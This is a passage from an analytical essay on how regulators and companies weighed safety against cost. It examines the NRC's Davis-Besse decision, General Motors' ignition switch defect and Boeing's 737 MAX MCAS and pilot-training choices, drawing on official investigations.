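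The Inspector General also found that the NRC appeared to require "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would shut a plant, although by law it needed only to lack "reasonable assurance" of safety. FENOC itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, and its licence required a shutdown if even one was. But nobody had seen a leak, or could look for one while the reactor was running. Some officials worried about losing in court, although FENOC's president had told the director that the company would stop the plant after a telephone call if NRC experts remained unconvinced.

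The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied for all the commissioners within ten days. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) accepted part of one finding, that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner, and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the agency considers the burden on owners only once safety is assured. The expert staff had agreed unanimously that the delay raised no significant safety concern, and the bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date. The cracks turned out as predicted. Meserve thought it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by the corrosion, since nobody at the meeting knew about it.

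Meserve was right about hindsight. The unanimous vote is weaker support for his reply, because it did not address whether FENOC had shown the plant to be safe. His reply also conflicts with the account of the director, who told investigators that there was no regulatory basis for the order. Meserve wrote that senior managers and the commissioners all believed a basis "clearly existed". If Meserve is correct, the NRC could have ordered the shutdown and chose not to.

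The evidence for a financial motive is mixed. Cost came up throughout the discussions, but nobody told investigators that they had accepted a danger to save FENOC money. In *Nuclear Regulation*, GAO (2004) found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute such a motive. The agency had kept no minutes of the decisive meeting and did not write down its safety reasoning until a year later. If staff had recorded their view of the hazard before anyone telephoned FENOC, the NRC could have checked whether the offer changed it.

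### An estimate above the limit

GAO also reconstructed the risk estimate. NRC staff put the chance of a nozzle ejection at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that it would then lead to core damage at 1 in 370. Together, these give a risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year, which roughly doubled the plant's estimated risk of core damage from all causes. The NRC put the risk from the delay alone at 1 in 200,000, but scaling the yearly figure to 47 days gives a higher risk of about 1 in 140,000.

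The yearly increase in risk was more than five times the level above which the NRC generally refused licence changes, and the figure for the delay was ten times the agency's guideline for relaxing a plant's technical requirements. NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks elsewhere. One official told GAO that the estimate had played no part in their recommendation, and another dismissed FENOC's measures as "window dressing". The operator assigned to the emergency cooling turned out to have other duties.

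The estimate also left out corrosion. Staff apparently assumed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals, although the NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could damage reactor parts. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was probably so uncertain that its value was doubtful. The NRC objected that GAO's draft was unbalanced.

### What the owner had let pass

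FENOC had seen signs of the leak for years. Between late 1998 and May 2001 its staff cleaned boric acid off the plant's air coolers 28 times. This had seldom been necessary before, but it became routine maintenance. Mainly because of cost, the company had for more than a decade put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. In the 2000 refuelling shutdown, workers did not finish cleaning the lid because the restart schedule left too little time. This looks like normalisation of deviance again, though here uncleared acid hid much of the evidence.

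FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), which drew on interviews with more than 120 people, reported "a focus on production, established by management", combined with doing the minimum that regulators required. Staff had come to believe that problems "were not serious unless they were proven to be". Senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety, one of the warning signs that the IAEA's advisers had listed in 1991. FENOC had a reason to blame its former senior managers, since it had replaced them and needed the NRC's permission to restart, but GAO lists much the same failings.

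The two-year shutdown was the largest cost, at about $640 million, of which $348 million was for replacement electricity. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest single fine up to then (*$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations*). The Engineer's *Nuclear fine* reports that $5 million of it was for restarting the reactor in 2000 without finding and stopping the leak.

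In January 2006 the Department of Justice announced, in *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*, that it would defer prosecuting the company (FENOC). It had also indicted two employees and a contractor. FENOC admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*, in EHS Today, explains that they were trying to persuade the agency that the plant could safely run past December 2001. The NRC had therefore made its decision partly on false information, which is some excuse for the agency but also a reason to insist on an inspection when the only evidence comes from the company that wants to avoid one.

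### Safety culture enters inspection

Until the hole was discovered, the NRC had rated Davis-Besse green, its best grade, under the inspection system it introduced in 2000. The system did not assess safety culture directly. In 1998 the commissioners had decided to infer the quality of management from a plant's results, and NRC officials told GAO in 2004 that closer scrutiny would amount to the agency managing the plants.

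By then the agency was already doing something similar at Davis-Besse. Before allowing a restart, it sent a special inspection team to examine how the company measured its safety culture. In a November 2003 survey, about 17 per cent of workers still thought management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems. The NRC let the plant restart in March 2004 on condition that outsiders assess its safety culture every year for five years. According to the NRC's account of the improvements, it declared itself satisfied in 2009.

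In 2006 the NRC extended the idea to every plant. Inspectors who find a violation now also consider whether it reflects a wider habit, such as poor decision-making or a failure to fix known problems. If the same weakness keeps appearing, the agency can ask the owner for a safety culture assessment, and it carries out its own at the worst-performing plants. This goes further than the non-binding 2011 policy statement. But inspectors still usually start from a fault they have found, and at Davis-Besse they saw the symptoms without recognising the fault.

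### The dispute over the NRC's purpose

Congress has since decided that the NRC is too cautious. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to rewrite its mission statement to call for efficient regulation that does not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the agency of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the cost of doing so. The order instructs the NRC to consider economic and national security benefits, sets an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, and calls for a less burdensome inspection system. The NRC continued both its critical safety functions and its work under the order during a lapse in federal funding, according to a notice on its *0350 Oversight Panel for 2002* page.

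The best argument for the change is that when a nuclear plant shuts down, other plants have to replace its electricity. After the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants in 1985, coal stations replaced much of their output. The economist Edson Severnini found in 2017 that babies born afterwards in the most polluted counties weighed less.

Davis-Besse could generate 882 megawatts, so it would have lost about one terawatt-hour of output over 47 idle days. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from European power stations kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour for coal and about 3 for gas. The NRC estimated that the delay added a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage. Even if such an accident killed 10,000 people, the delay would cause an expected 0.05 deaths. European figures may not fit Ohio, but the NRC's estimate would have to be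 about 60 times too low before an early shutdown prevented more deaths than it caused, even if gas replaced the lost power.

Opponents can point out that the estimate left out the most dangerous thing in the plant, so nobody knows how far wrong it was. They can also point out that the corrosion kept Davis-Besse shut for about 16 times as long as the delay the NRC had granted. Insisting on a clean lid in 2000 might have lost a few days' output but saved most of two years' worth. The NRC was already trying to reduce the burden on owners in 2001, so the near miss happened under a regulator that took cost into account.

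Another objection concerns the regulator's independence. In June 2025 the president dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was removed without cause and contrary to law. FENOC already had a strong incentive to count the benefits of running its reactor. If the regulator must count them too, and the White House can remove commissioners it disagrees with, the public is less protected when an owner is too optimistic.

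In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what counts as adequate protection of the public, though it may weigh cost for any measures beyond that. This limit rule is still law, and Meserve put safety and cost in the same order in 2003. An executive order cannot override the rule, and the agency's 2026 proposal on radiation exposure would not change the legal limits.

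Supporters can therefore say that the benefits of nuclear power enter only after safety is assured. Opponents worry about the cases that one NRC official called "gray", where staff must judge whether the evidence amounts to reasonable assurance. A fixed deadline makes such cases harder, because staff may run out of time before their doubts are resolved. The law requires the applicant to resolve those doubts. It also did so in 2001, but NRC staff took on the burden themselves without any change in the rules.

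## General Motors, 2004–2014: a defect filed as an inconvenience

The people who argued about Challenger and Davis-Besse knew they were discussing a danger. Engineers and managers at General Motors (GM), however, spent years treating a faulty ignition switch as an annoyance, so they asked whether a repair was worth the money. The switch was in small cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, which GM began to recall in February 2014, more than eleven years after the first of them went on sale.

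### How a knee could disable an airbag

A spring-loaded plunger inside the switch holds the key in the Run position. GM's 2001 specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the key from Run back to Accessory, which powers little more than the radio. A half-kilogram weight hanging 3 cm from the centre of the switch exerts about that much torque.

Prototypes repeatedly failed this test, as GM later admitted in a statement of facts attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The supplier warned that a stiffer switch could strain other components, cause delay and raise costs. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge, did not want to slow production or compromise the switch's electrical performance, and told the supplier by email to carry on. He signed it "Ray (tired of the switch from hell) DeGiorgio", as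 MPR News reported in *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*.

In the finished cars, a driver's knee could knock the key out of Run. A heavy key ring made this easier because it could slide to one end of the slot in the key's head and pull with more leverage. When the key turned, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The module that fires the airbags also lost power, so the front airbags might not inflate in a crash, including one the fault had helped to cause.

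### No acceptable business case

In October 2004 GM staff filed an internal report that the key might turn while the car was being driven. GM closed the report without action on the grounds that the ignition switch met requirements, according to a company chronology published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2014). The switch did not meet them. In November GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries, spread over five years, into changing the switch's design for new cars.

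Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, investigated the delay for GM's board. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes two committees that considered solutions. One included engineers from different vehicle systems so that they would notice when a fault in one system affected another. The engineers working on the stalls did not realise that the airbags would fail, although some GM employees had understood since at least 2001 that a loss of power would disable the airbags.

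A presentation in March 2005 offered two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM closed the inquiry that month, after its engineers concluded that every option would take too long, cost too much and still leave some chance of the key turning, so none was "an acceptable business case". The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance disagreed. He thought the sudden loss of power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem and that GM should fix it regardless of cost. Like his colleagues, he had not thought of the airbags, so he reached the right conclusion from the same facts they had.

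A second inquiry opened in May, after a manager pointed out that GM was having to buy Cobalts back from customers. Engineers agreed to replace the slot in the key with a small hole, then changed their minds. GM has since admitted that the new key would have cost less than a dollar a car and significantly reduced the shutoffs. A stronger switch would have cost under a dollar more per car, plus $400,000 for tooling, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014).

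A separate group dealt with cars already on the road. In June 2005 two executives in charge of safety drove a Cobalt and found that they could easily switch it off with a knee. GM told the press that it did not consider this a safety concern. A Cleveland newspaper wrote that it was "pretty funny to hear somebody pretend" this was true. That summer the matter went no further than the first stage of GM's recall process, because the people who met to discuss it agreed that it was not about safety.

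GM instead sent dealers a bulletin offering customers who complained an insert that turned the slot in their key into a hole. About 430 customers received one over the next nine years. A senior manager had the word "stall" left out of the bulletin to avoid attracting attention from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator. Dealers who searched for "stall" would therefore not find the bulletin.

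### The new switch with the old number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger, which was much harder to turn by accident. Against GM's normal practice, he kept the old part number. Cars already sold still had the weak switch, and nobody could tell the two versions apart without opening the switches. Investigators later noticed that airbags were failing in older Cobalts but not in newer ones. They could not explain why, since the records showed the same switch in both.

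Outsiders linked the ignition switch to the airbag failures before GM's engineers did. In October 2006 two teenagers died in Wisconsin in a Cobalt crash in which the airbags did not inflate. Keith Young, a state trooper, found the key in the Accessory position, located GM's bulletin and concluded that the switch had disabled the airbags. A team from Indiana University reached the same conclusion in 2007. GM had Young's report on file that year, but no engineer investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014.

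GM's lawyers pressed for a new investigation in 2011, after lawsuits over several crashes, but it made little progress for months. In March 2012 a group of engineers went to a salvage yard, where one of them noticed how easily the key turned. They sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for fishing scales to measure the force. Measurements with better instruments confirmed the result in May.

The law gave GM five working days to report a known safety defect, but GM took about 20 months. During that time a 23-year-old man died in Quebec in a Cobalt whose airbag did not inflate. In April 2013 a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia showed DeGiorgio X-rays of the two different switches. DeGiorgio denied under oath that he knew of any change. The next day he took apart two switches and saw the difference. GM obtained documentary proof of the change in October and decided on a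 recall in January 2014. The recall began with about 700,000 cars and later grew to 2.6 million.

GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch. Its victims' fund later paid $594.5 million to 275 injured people and the families of 124 people who died (CNNMoney, 2015). The fund's lawyers rejected 91 per cent of the 4,343 claims (Fortune, 2015). The switch may still have caused fewer than 124 deaths, because the lawyers made no technical evaluations and another factor, such as drink-driving or an unworn seat belt, may have played a part in 61 per cent of the successful claims (Autoblog, 2015).

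Fitting the stronger switch to all 2.6 million cars from the start would have cost less than $3 million. Each bereaved family received at least $1 million, so preventing three deaths would have covered the cost. Even cost-benefit balancing, the most permissive of the four rules for weighing safety against cost, would have required the change if anyone had estimated the deaths.

### The label that let cost in

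GM's formal procedure put the questions in the right order. Staff were to decide whether a defect affected safety, and to consider the cost of a repair only if it did not. But they classed the switch as a non-safety issue when they opened the first inquiry, before the engineers working on it had found out what else lost power when the key turned. The committees could then reject repairs because of their price. Valukas wrote that cost "would have been immaterial" if GM had categorised the problem properly. He told the Senate that the engineers focused on cost because they did not understand that they were dealing with a safety defect (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

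The label also affected how hard GM investigated the stalls. The company regarded them as a matter of "customer convenience", according to the internal report quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. Few firms would trace every circuit in a car to resolve a convenience complaint, so GM was unlikely to do the work that could have corrected the label. The shuttle managers had made a similar mistake when they stopped classing seal erosion as an anomaly and it dropped out of their tracking system.

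Once GM had labelled the stalls an inconvenience, anyone who disagreed had to prove that they were dangerous. NHTSA officials complained in 2013 that GM's process seemed "to focus on proving the issue [wa]s not a safety defect", according to notes by GM's safety director. GM could have asked for evidence before ruling out a danger, because an engine that cuts out in traffic is more serious than a rattling door. A carmaker receives too many complaints to treat every one as deadly until someone proves otherwise.

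Valukas's explanation works less well after the spring of 2012, when some staff knew that the switch was disabling airbags. They should then have stopped considering cost. Instead, as GM admitted to the U.S. Attorney's Office, some of them wanted an affordable repair that customers would like, enough spare parts, and a full explanation for the regulator. They met "offline", outside the formal recall process. In December 2013 a director argued against a rushed decision because GM could not yet repair the cars. She reasonably worried about alarming owners without offering a repair, but GM could have warned them to remove everything except the key from their key rings. The rule that excluded cost applied only after a committee had formally declared a safety defect, and staff could delay that by not asking the committee to decide.

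### Did cost shape the label?

Valukas found "no evidence that any employee made an explicit trade-off between safety and cost", though he also wrote that cost-cutting "impacted all aspects of the business". WSWS (2014), a socialist news site hostile to GM, quotes both remarks. There are signs that the engineers sincerely believed the defect was an inconvenience. A Cobalt quality manager still thought of it that way after the engine cut out while he was driving, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*.

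The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, replied that GM had every reason to know that stalling was dangerous. In 1976 a federal judge had ruled against the company over a fuel system fault that could make a car stop running. The judge wrote that the driver would have to abandon the car in traffic or try to pull over, and that "Both situations are dangerous." In May 2004, six months before the first Cobalt inquiry, GM's recall committee approved a safety recall of some sport utility vehicles because an electrical fault could stall them. Valukas discussed events leading up to that recall but did not mention the recall. The Center concluded that Valukas had designed the report to protect GM from prosecution.

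This is strong evidence that the company knew stalling could be a safety defect, but weaker evidence of what each engineer believed. GM had approved the 2004 recall only after a long dispute with NHTSA, which agreed that stalls were not always safety issues. GM's inaction after March 2010 is harder to excuse. That month it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault, accepting that losing power steering was a safety defect in itself. The faulty ignition switch also cut power steering, among other effects, but GM did not recall the cars for it until 2014.

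Cost may have influenced how GM classified the defect even if no one compared the price of a switch with a life. In 2005, GM staff were trying to persuade NHTSA that defects causing stalls did not necessarily require a recall. Treating all such defects as safety defects would have meant more recalls, so GM had a financial interest in opposing that rule even though this repair was cheap. The influence of cost is an inference, and the staff may simply have believed what they told the regulator.

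The lack of a written trade-off proves little, because GM had learned that such a document could hurt it in court. Jennings and Trautman recount in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* that a GM engineer, in a 1973 memo, valued a death at $200,000 and calculated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 a car. The memo later emerged in lawsuits. In one of them, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages in 1999, though the judge reduced the award.

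Valukas was also not fully independent, because his law firm was GM's outside counsel and he represented the company in its 2015 settlement with prosecutors. He told Congress in June 2014 that he had found nobody who deliberately withheld what they considered safety information about the Cobalt. Fifteen months later, GM admitted that some of its staff had kept a known safety defect out of the normal recall process and that the company had failed to tell NHTSA about it. The admission supports his account of the early years but is much more critical of GM's conduct in the last two.

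In October 2005 a GM employee was driving a Chevrolet Impala at 45 miles per hour when she hit a pothole and the engine cut out. "I think this is a serious safety problem", she wrote, and predicted a "big recall". GM recalled the Impala in June 2014, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). Another employee, Steven Oakley, told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed GM had forced out his predecessor for doing so.

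### What GM changed

Mary Barra, who became GM's chief executive in January 2014, dismissed 15 people and moved safety decisions to the highest levels of the company. GM appointed a vice president for global vehicle safety and added 35 safety investigators. It also started Speak Up for Safety, a programme for employees to report hazards, and rewarded useful reports with thank-you calls, lunches with Barra or a plaque (Godown, 2014, *GM's Responses to Additional Questions for the Record*).

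Barra also told Congress that GM now considered a stall a safety issue and would act whenever a defect in the car caused one. The change corrects that mistake, but GM could still classify some other fault before investigating it.

GM paid NHTSA $35 million, the maximum penalty for failing to report the defect. In September 2015 prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud. Congress had not made failure to report a defect a crime in itself. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if GM complied with terms that included a $900 million forfeiture and an independent monitor. The monitor could examine how GM followed its recall process and whether engineering findings from lawsuits reached the people who decided on recalls, but could not review whether particular decisions were correct. Fortune (2016) reported that by September 2016 GM had paid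 about $2 billion in penalties and settlements over the switch.

The early evidence on whether these changes worked is mixed. By mid-June 2014 GM had announced 44 recalls that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles. Some of the cars dated back to the 2000 model year, so the recalls show that GM was clearing a backlog, but not yet that it was finding new defects sooner. Diana DeGette, a member of the House committee, said a source close to the company had told her that the dismissals made staff more afraid of losing their jobs.

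In a later dispute, starting in 2016, GM asked NHTSA to exempt about 6 million trucks and sport utility vehicles from the recall of airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata, some of which had exploded in other makers' cars. GM argued that the defect was inconsequential to safety in its own vehicles, and it expected a recall to cost about $1.2 billion. NHTSA refused in November 2020, and GM recalled the vehicles. GM still had a financial reason to classify a defect as minor, but this time it had to support that classification with test results before a regulator that could reject it.

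## Boeing 737 MAX, 2011–2019: a training promise made before the hazard analysis

GM's staff weighed the cost of a repair because they had classed a dangerous switch as an inconvenience, whereas Boeing made its commercial commitment before there was any hazard to classify. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of every 737 MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before flying the new one. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

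Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The report reads like an argument against Boeing, but it relies heavily on the company's own emails and documents.

### No new simulator training

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines expected to burn up to 15 per cent less fuel. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told staff that Boeing would probably respond with a new small aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August 2011 Boeing had decided to put bigger engines on the 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, against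 $10 billion for a new design. Modifying the 737 also saved time. Larcker and Tayan's *Boeing 737 MAX* reports that a modified aircraft takes three to five years to design, build and certify, and a new one takes five to nine.

The FAA decides how much extra training pilots need when they move to a new version of an aircraft. At Level A they read printed material, at Level B they take a computer course, and from Level C up they train in a simulator or the aircraft itself. Simulator sessions are expensive, and Boeing aimed for Level B, with no more than 16 hours of study. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told investigators this was a "design objective".

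Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft. At the minimum of $1 million per aircraft, the rebate could have cost Boeing about $391 million. That $1 million was less than a tenth of the profit that Moody's, the credit-rating agency, estimated Boeing made on each MAX. Losing sales to Airbus was probably a greater threat to Boeing. In 2015 its chief technical pilot wrote that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators.

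Keeping the two versions alike has a safety benefit because many pilots fly both, and similar cockpits make them less likely to follow the wrong procedure in an emergency. But in July 2014, before Boeing knew what the new aircraft would require of pilots, it announced that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA was still questioning that assumption and gave provisional approval only in August 2016. In the meantime, any evidence that pilots needed practice would have cost Boeing money and embarrassed it in front of its customers.

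### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low to the ground, so the MAX's bigger engines would not fit in the old position. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft flew when its nose was high. Adding thrust could push the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre the control column also became easier to pull, although the rules required its resistance to increase smoothly.

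Boeing corrected the handling with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A small vane on the side of the nose measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

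The original version of MCAS worked at high speed and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees each time. In March 2016, after flight tests had also shown a handling problem near the stall at low speed, Teal and the programme's general manager approved a redesign. MCAS could now move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, about four times as far, and could do so again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Teal later told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He was responsible for approving the design but did not directly supervise the engineers who produced it.

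Engineers grade each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the grade determines how rare the failure must be. FAA rules require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. The US National Transportation Safety Board explained in 2019 that Boeing had graded a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. This grade made it acceptable for MCAS to depend on one sensor.

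The grade depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would feel the nose drop, pull back and, if it kept happening, cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, which 737 pilots already learn to do. Under federal guidance, pilots are assumed to react within four seconds. In November 2012, however, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

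The finding appeared in at least six versions of an internal Boeing document between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had no record of sharing any of them with the FAA, and that the rules did not require it to do so.

One slow reaction does not show that most pilots would be slow. The crew that flew the Lion Air jet the day before it crashed faced the same fault and landed safely, though only after a third pilot in the spare cockpit seat told them what to do. Boeing could have tested its assumption on a range of airline pilots in a simulator. If many had struggled, Boeing would also have had strong evidence that the MAX needed simulator training.

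Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, it acknowledged that its engineers had recognised that one sensor could send a false signal but, on "engineering judgment", had not analysed that possibility. They had also judged repeated false activations to be no worse than a single one. In the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Boeing maintained that none of this broke FAA rules, and the FAA agreed in a draft review in February 2019.

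### What the training goal kept out

Boeing's staff sometimes gave training as a reason for their decisions. The minutes of a June 2013 meeting record a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, because emphasising that it was new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The description was technically defensible, since MCAS was part of speed trim. But the staff chose it for its effect on the FAA's scrutiny, before the agency had decided how closely to examine MCAS.

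That year Boeing also considered a backup check on airspeed. An aircraft normally measures its airspeed with small pressure tubes on the nose, which can fail. Boeing's 787 can also estimate airspeed from other data, such as satellite position and the wing's angle to the air. A Boeing technical pilot warned that making this "synthetic airspeed" standard on the MAX would "likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training". A year later, a Boeing study of accidents in which pilots had lost control recommended the feature for both the MAX and the previous 737.

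Boeing never fitted synthetic airspeed to the MAX. One of its engineers complained internally that managers had rejected the feature three times because of cost and training, and the Seattle Times reported that Teal made the final decision. The MAX's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, told investigators that he had not heard of the proposal until it was in the news. The feature might not have prevented either crash. It could have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed, but the Ethiopian crew diagnosed the problem correctly without it. The episode is stronger evidence about the order of decisions, because the effect on training counted against the feature before anyone had established how much safer it would make the aircraft.

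The dispute over what pilots should know also involved training. Hours after the 2016 redesign won approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had just become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In 2017, when some foreign airlines asked about simulator sessions, the chief technical pilot argued against the sessions and talked one airline out of them. Earlier that year, he had written of a simulator requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". Boeing had already given his team an award for its work on the Level B training.

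Boeing's lawyers replied in September 2020 that the company had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines about MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing did not hide the system's existence from regulators. Its stronger complaint is that Boeing withheld the ten-second test and did not clearly explain the redesign, which the FAA needed to know about to judge the training.

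The evidence linking the training goal to the single sensor is weaker. Emails show that the goal influenced the description of MCAS and the airspeed proposal, but no such document explains why Boeing used one sensor. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, attributes the choice to cost and simplicity. Engineers may also have seen no need for a second sensor because they trusted pilots to recover the aircraft. That trust suited the training goal, because pilots need no special practice if recovery is easy.

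### Engineers who certify for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing pays these authorised representatives, but they act for the FAA when they confirm that a design meets the agency's rules. Delegated certification gives the agency access to people who know the aircraft well, but their careers depend on the company whose work they approve.

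One representative agreed to the 2013 plan to describe MCAS as part of speed trim. At least four knew about the ten-second test. In 2016 another representative asked how pilots would cope with repeated activations and faulty sensor data, but did not take the concern to the FAA after Boeing's test pilots discounted it. When a second engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague answered "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the tail badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

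Another representative let Boeing postpone repairing a warning light meant to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. A software error had disabled the light on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020 and did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure conceded that not every such failure to disclose broke the FAA's rules.

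In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its delegated staff, and more than 520 people took part. Among the representatives who responded, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and four in five of those had experienced it more than once. Some 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule, and confusion between their two roles as Boeing specialists and agents of the FAA.

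Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97 per cent of those surveyed knew how to report undue pressure. This did not address the 29 per cent who were afraid to report it. However, the survey recorded only perceptions, so it could not show how often pressure changed a finding. Without figures from other manufacturers, it is also unclear whether Boeing was unusual.

Returning delegated work to the FAA would not necessarily solve the problem. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on lightning protection for the 787 and sided with Boeing. In a 2020 draft survey, 43 per cent of the agency's safety staff who responded thought it delegated too much, but 34 per cent said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report safety issues. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but made it unlawful for a manufacturer's managers to interfere with delegated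 staff. It also required companies to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

### Fifteen crashes over the life of the fleet

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle a tail surface that moves on its own. The draft order mentioned MCAS, but the published version did not. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines three days later, after they asked about it. Boeing also began work on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019.

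In early December FAA engineers estimated what would happen if nobody corrected MCAS. They assumed that 4,800 aircraft would each fly for about 30 years, that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation, and that each crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground. Even after allowing for the reminder to pilots, they estimated more than 15 fatal crashes, about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths.

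The FAA kept the aircraft flying, and the arithmetic behind the estimate helps explain why. If pilots failed to recover from one in 100 false activations, fifteen crashes would imply about 1,500 false activations over 144,000 aircraft-years, or roughly one per aircraft per century. At that rate, 400 aircraft would have between two and three in the seven months until the new software was due. The chance of a crash would then depend almost entirely on the pilots.

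| Crews who fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before the new software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 70% |

The FAA assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to handle a false activation. On that assumption, the risk of waiting a few months looked small, though the long-term risk was plainly unacceptable. But nobody had measured the failure rate, and the evidence available in December 2018 pointed to a worse one. A Boeing pilot had failed to react in time in the simulator. Of the two crews known to have faced a false activation in flight, one had crashed and the other had needed help from a third pilot. If the failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of a crash in the first two activations would be about 2 per cent.

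Warning crews about MCAS was not enough to ensure that they could recover. FAA officials could argue that the Lion Air pilots had not known about the system and that crews now did, and Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to wait by saying that "Pilots are part of the system". But the Ethiopian crew cut the power to the tail motor, as the procedure required, and then could not turn the tail back by hand because the forces on it were too great. The estimate reduced all the uncertainty about recovery to one number, which was too optimistic.

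The FAA's other explanation was that it lacked data. Stephen Dickson, who became its head in 2019, told Congress that the agency had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. But in later written answers, he said that the FAA knew a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS and had already decided that the design must change. As with Challenger and Davis-Besse, the burden of proof had shifted to those who wanted to stop operating.

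The people with authority to ground the MAX may not have weighed the estimate. A review board in Seattle considered it on 11 December, but Bahrami said a year later that he was not familiar with the details. The FAA refused to tell the committee which senior officials had known of it. In February 2019 Bahrami's team described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing was meanwhile asking the FAA to require only the lowest level of training on MCAS, which was printed material. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387.

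The Ethiopian jet crashed on 10 March 2019. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March, and it remained grounded in the United States until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, after pilots used the wrong emergency procedures in tests. By then the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, about 49 times the most it could have owed Southwest.

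### Did the merger change Boeing?

A popular explanation traces these decisions to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, a rival in financial trouble. The column in Communications of the ACM repeats a common joke that McDonnell Douglas bought Boeing with Boeing's money. Supporters of this explanation argue that managers from the smaller company replaced an engineering culture with one focused on controlling costs and on the share price.

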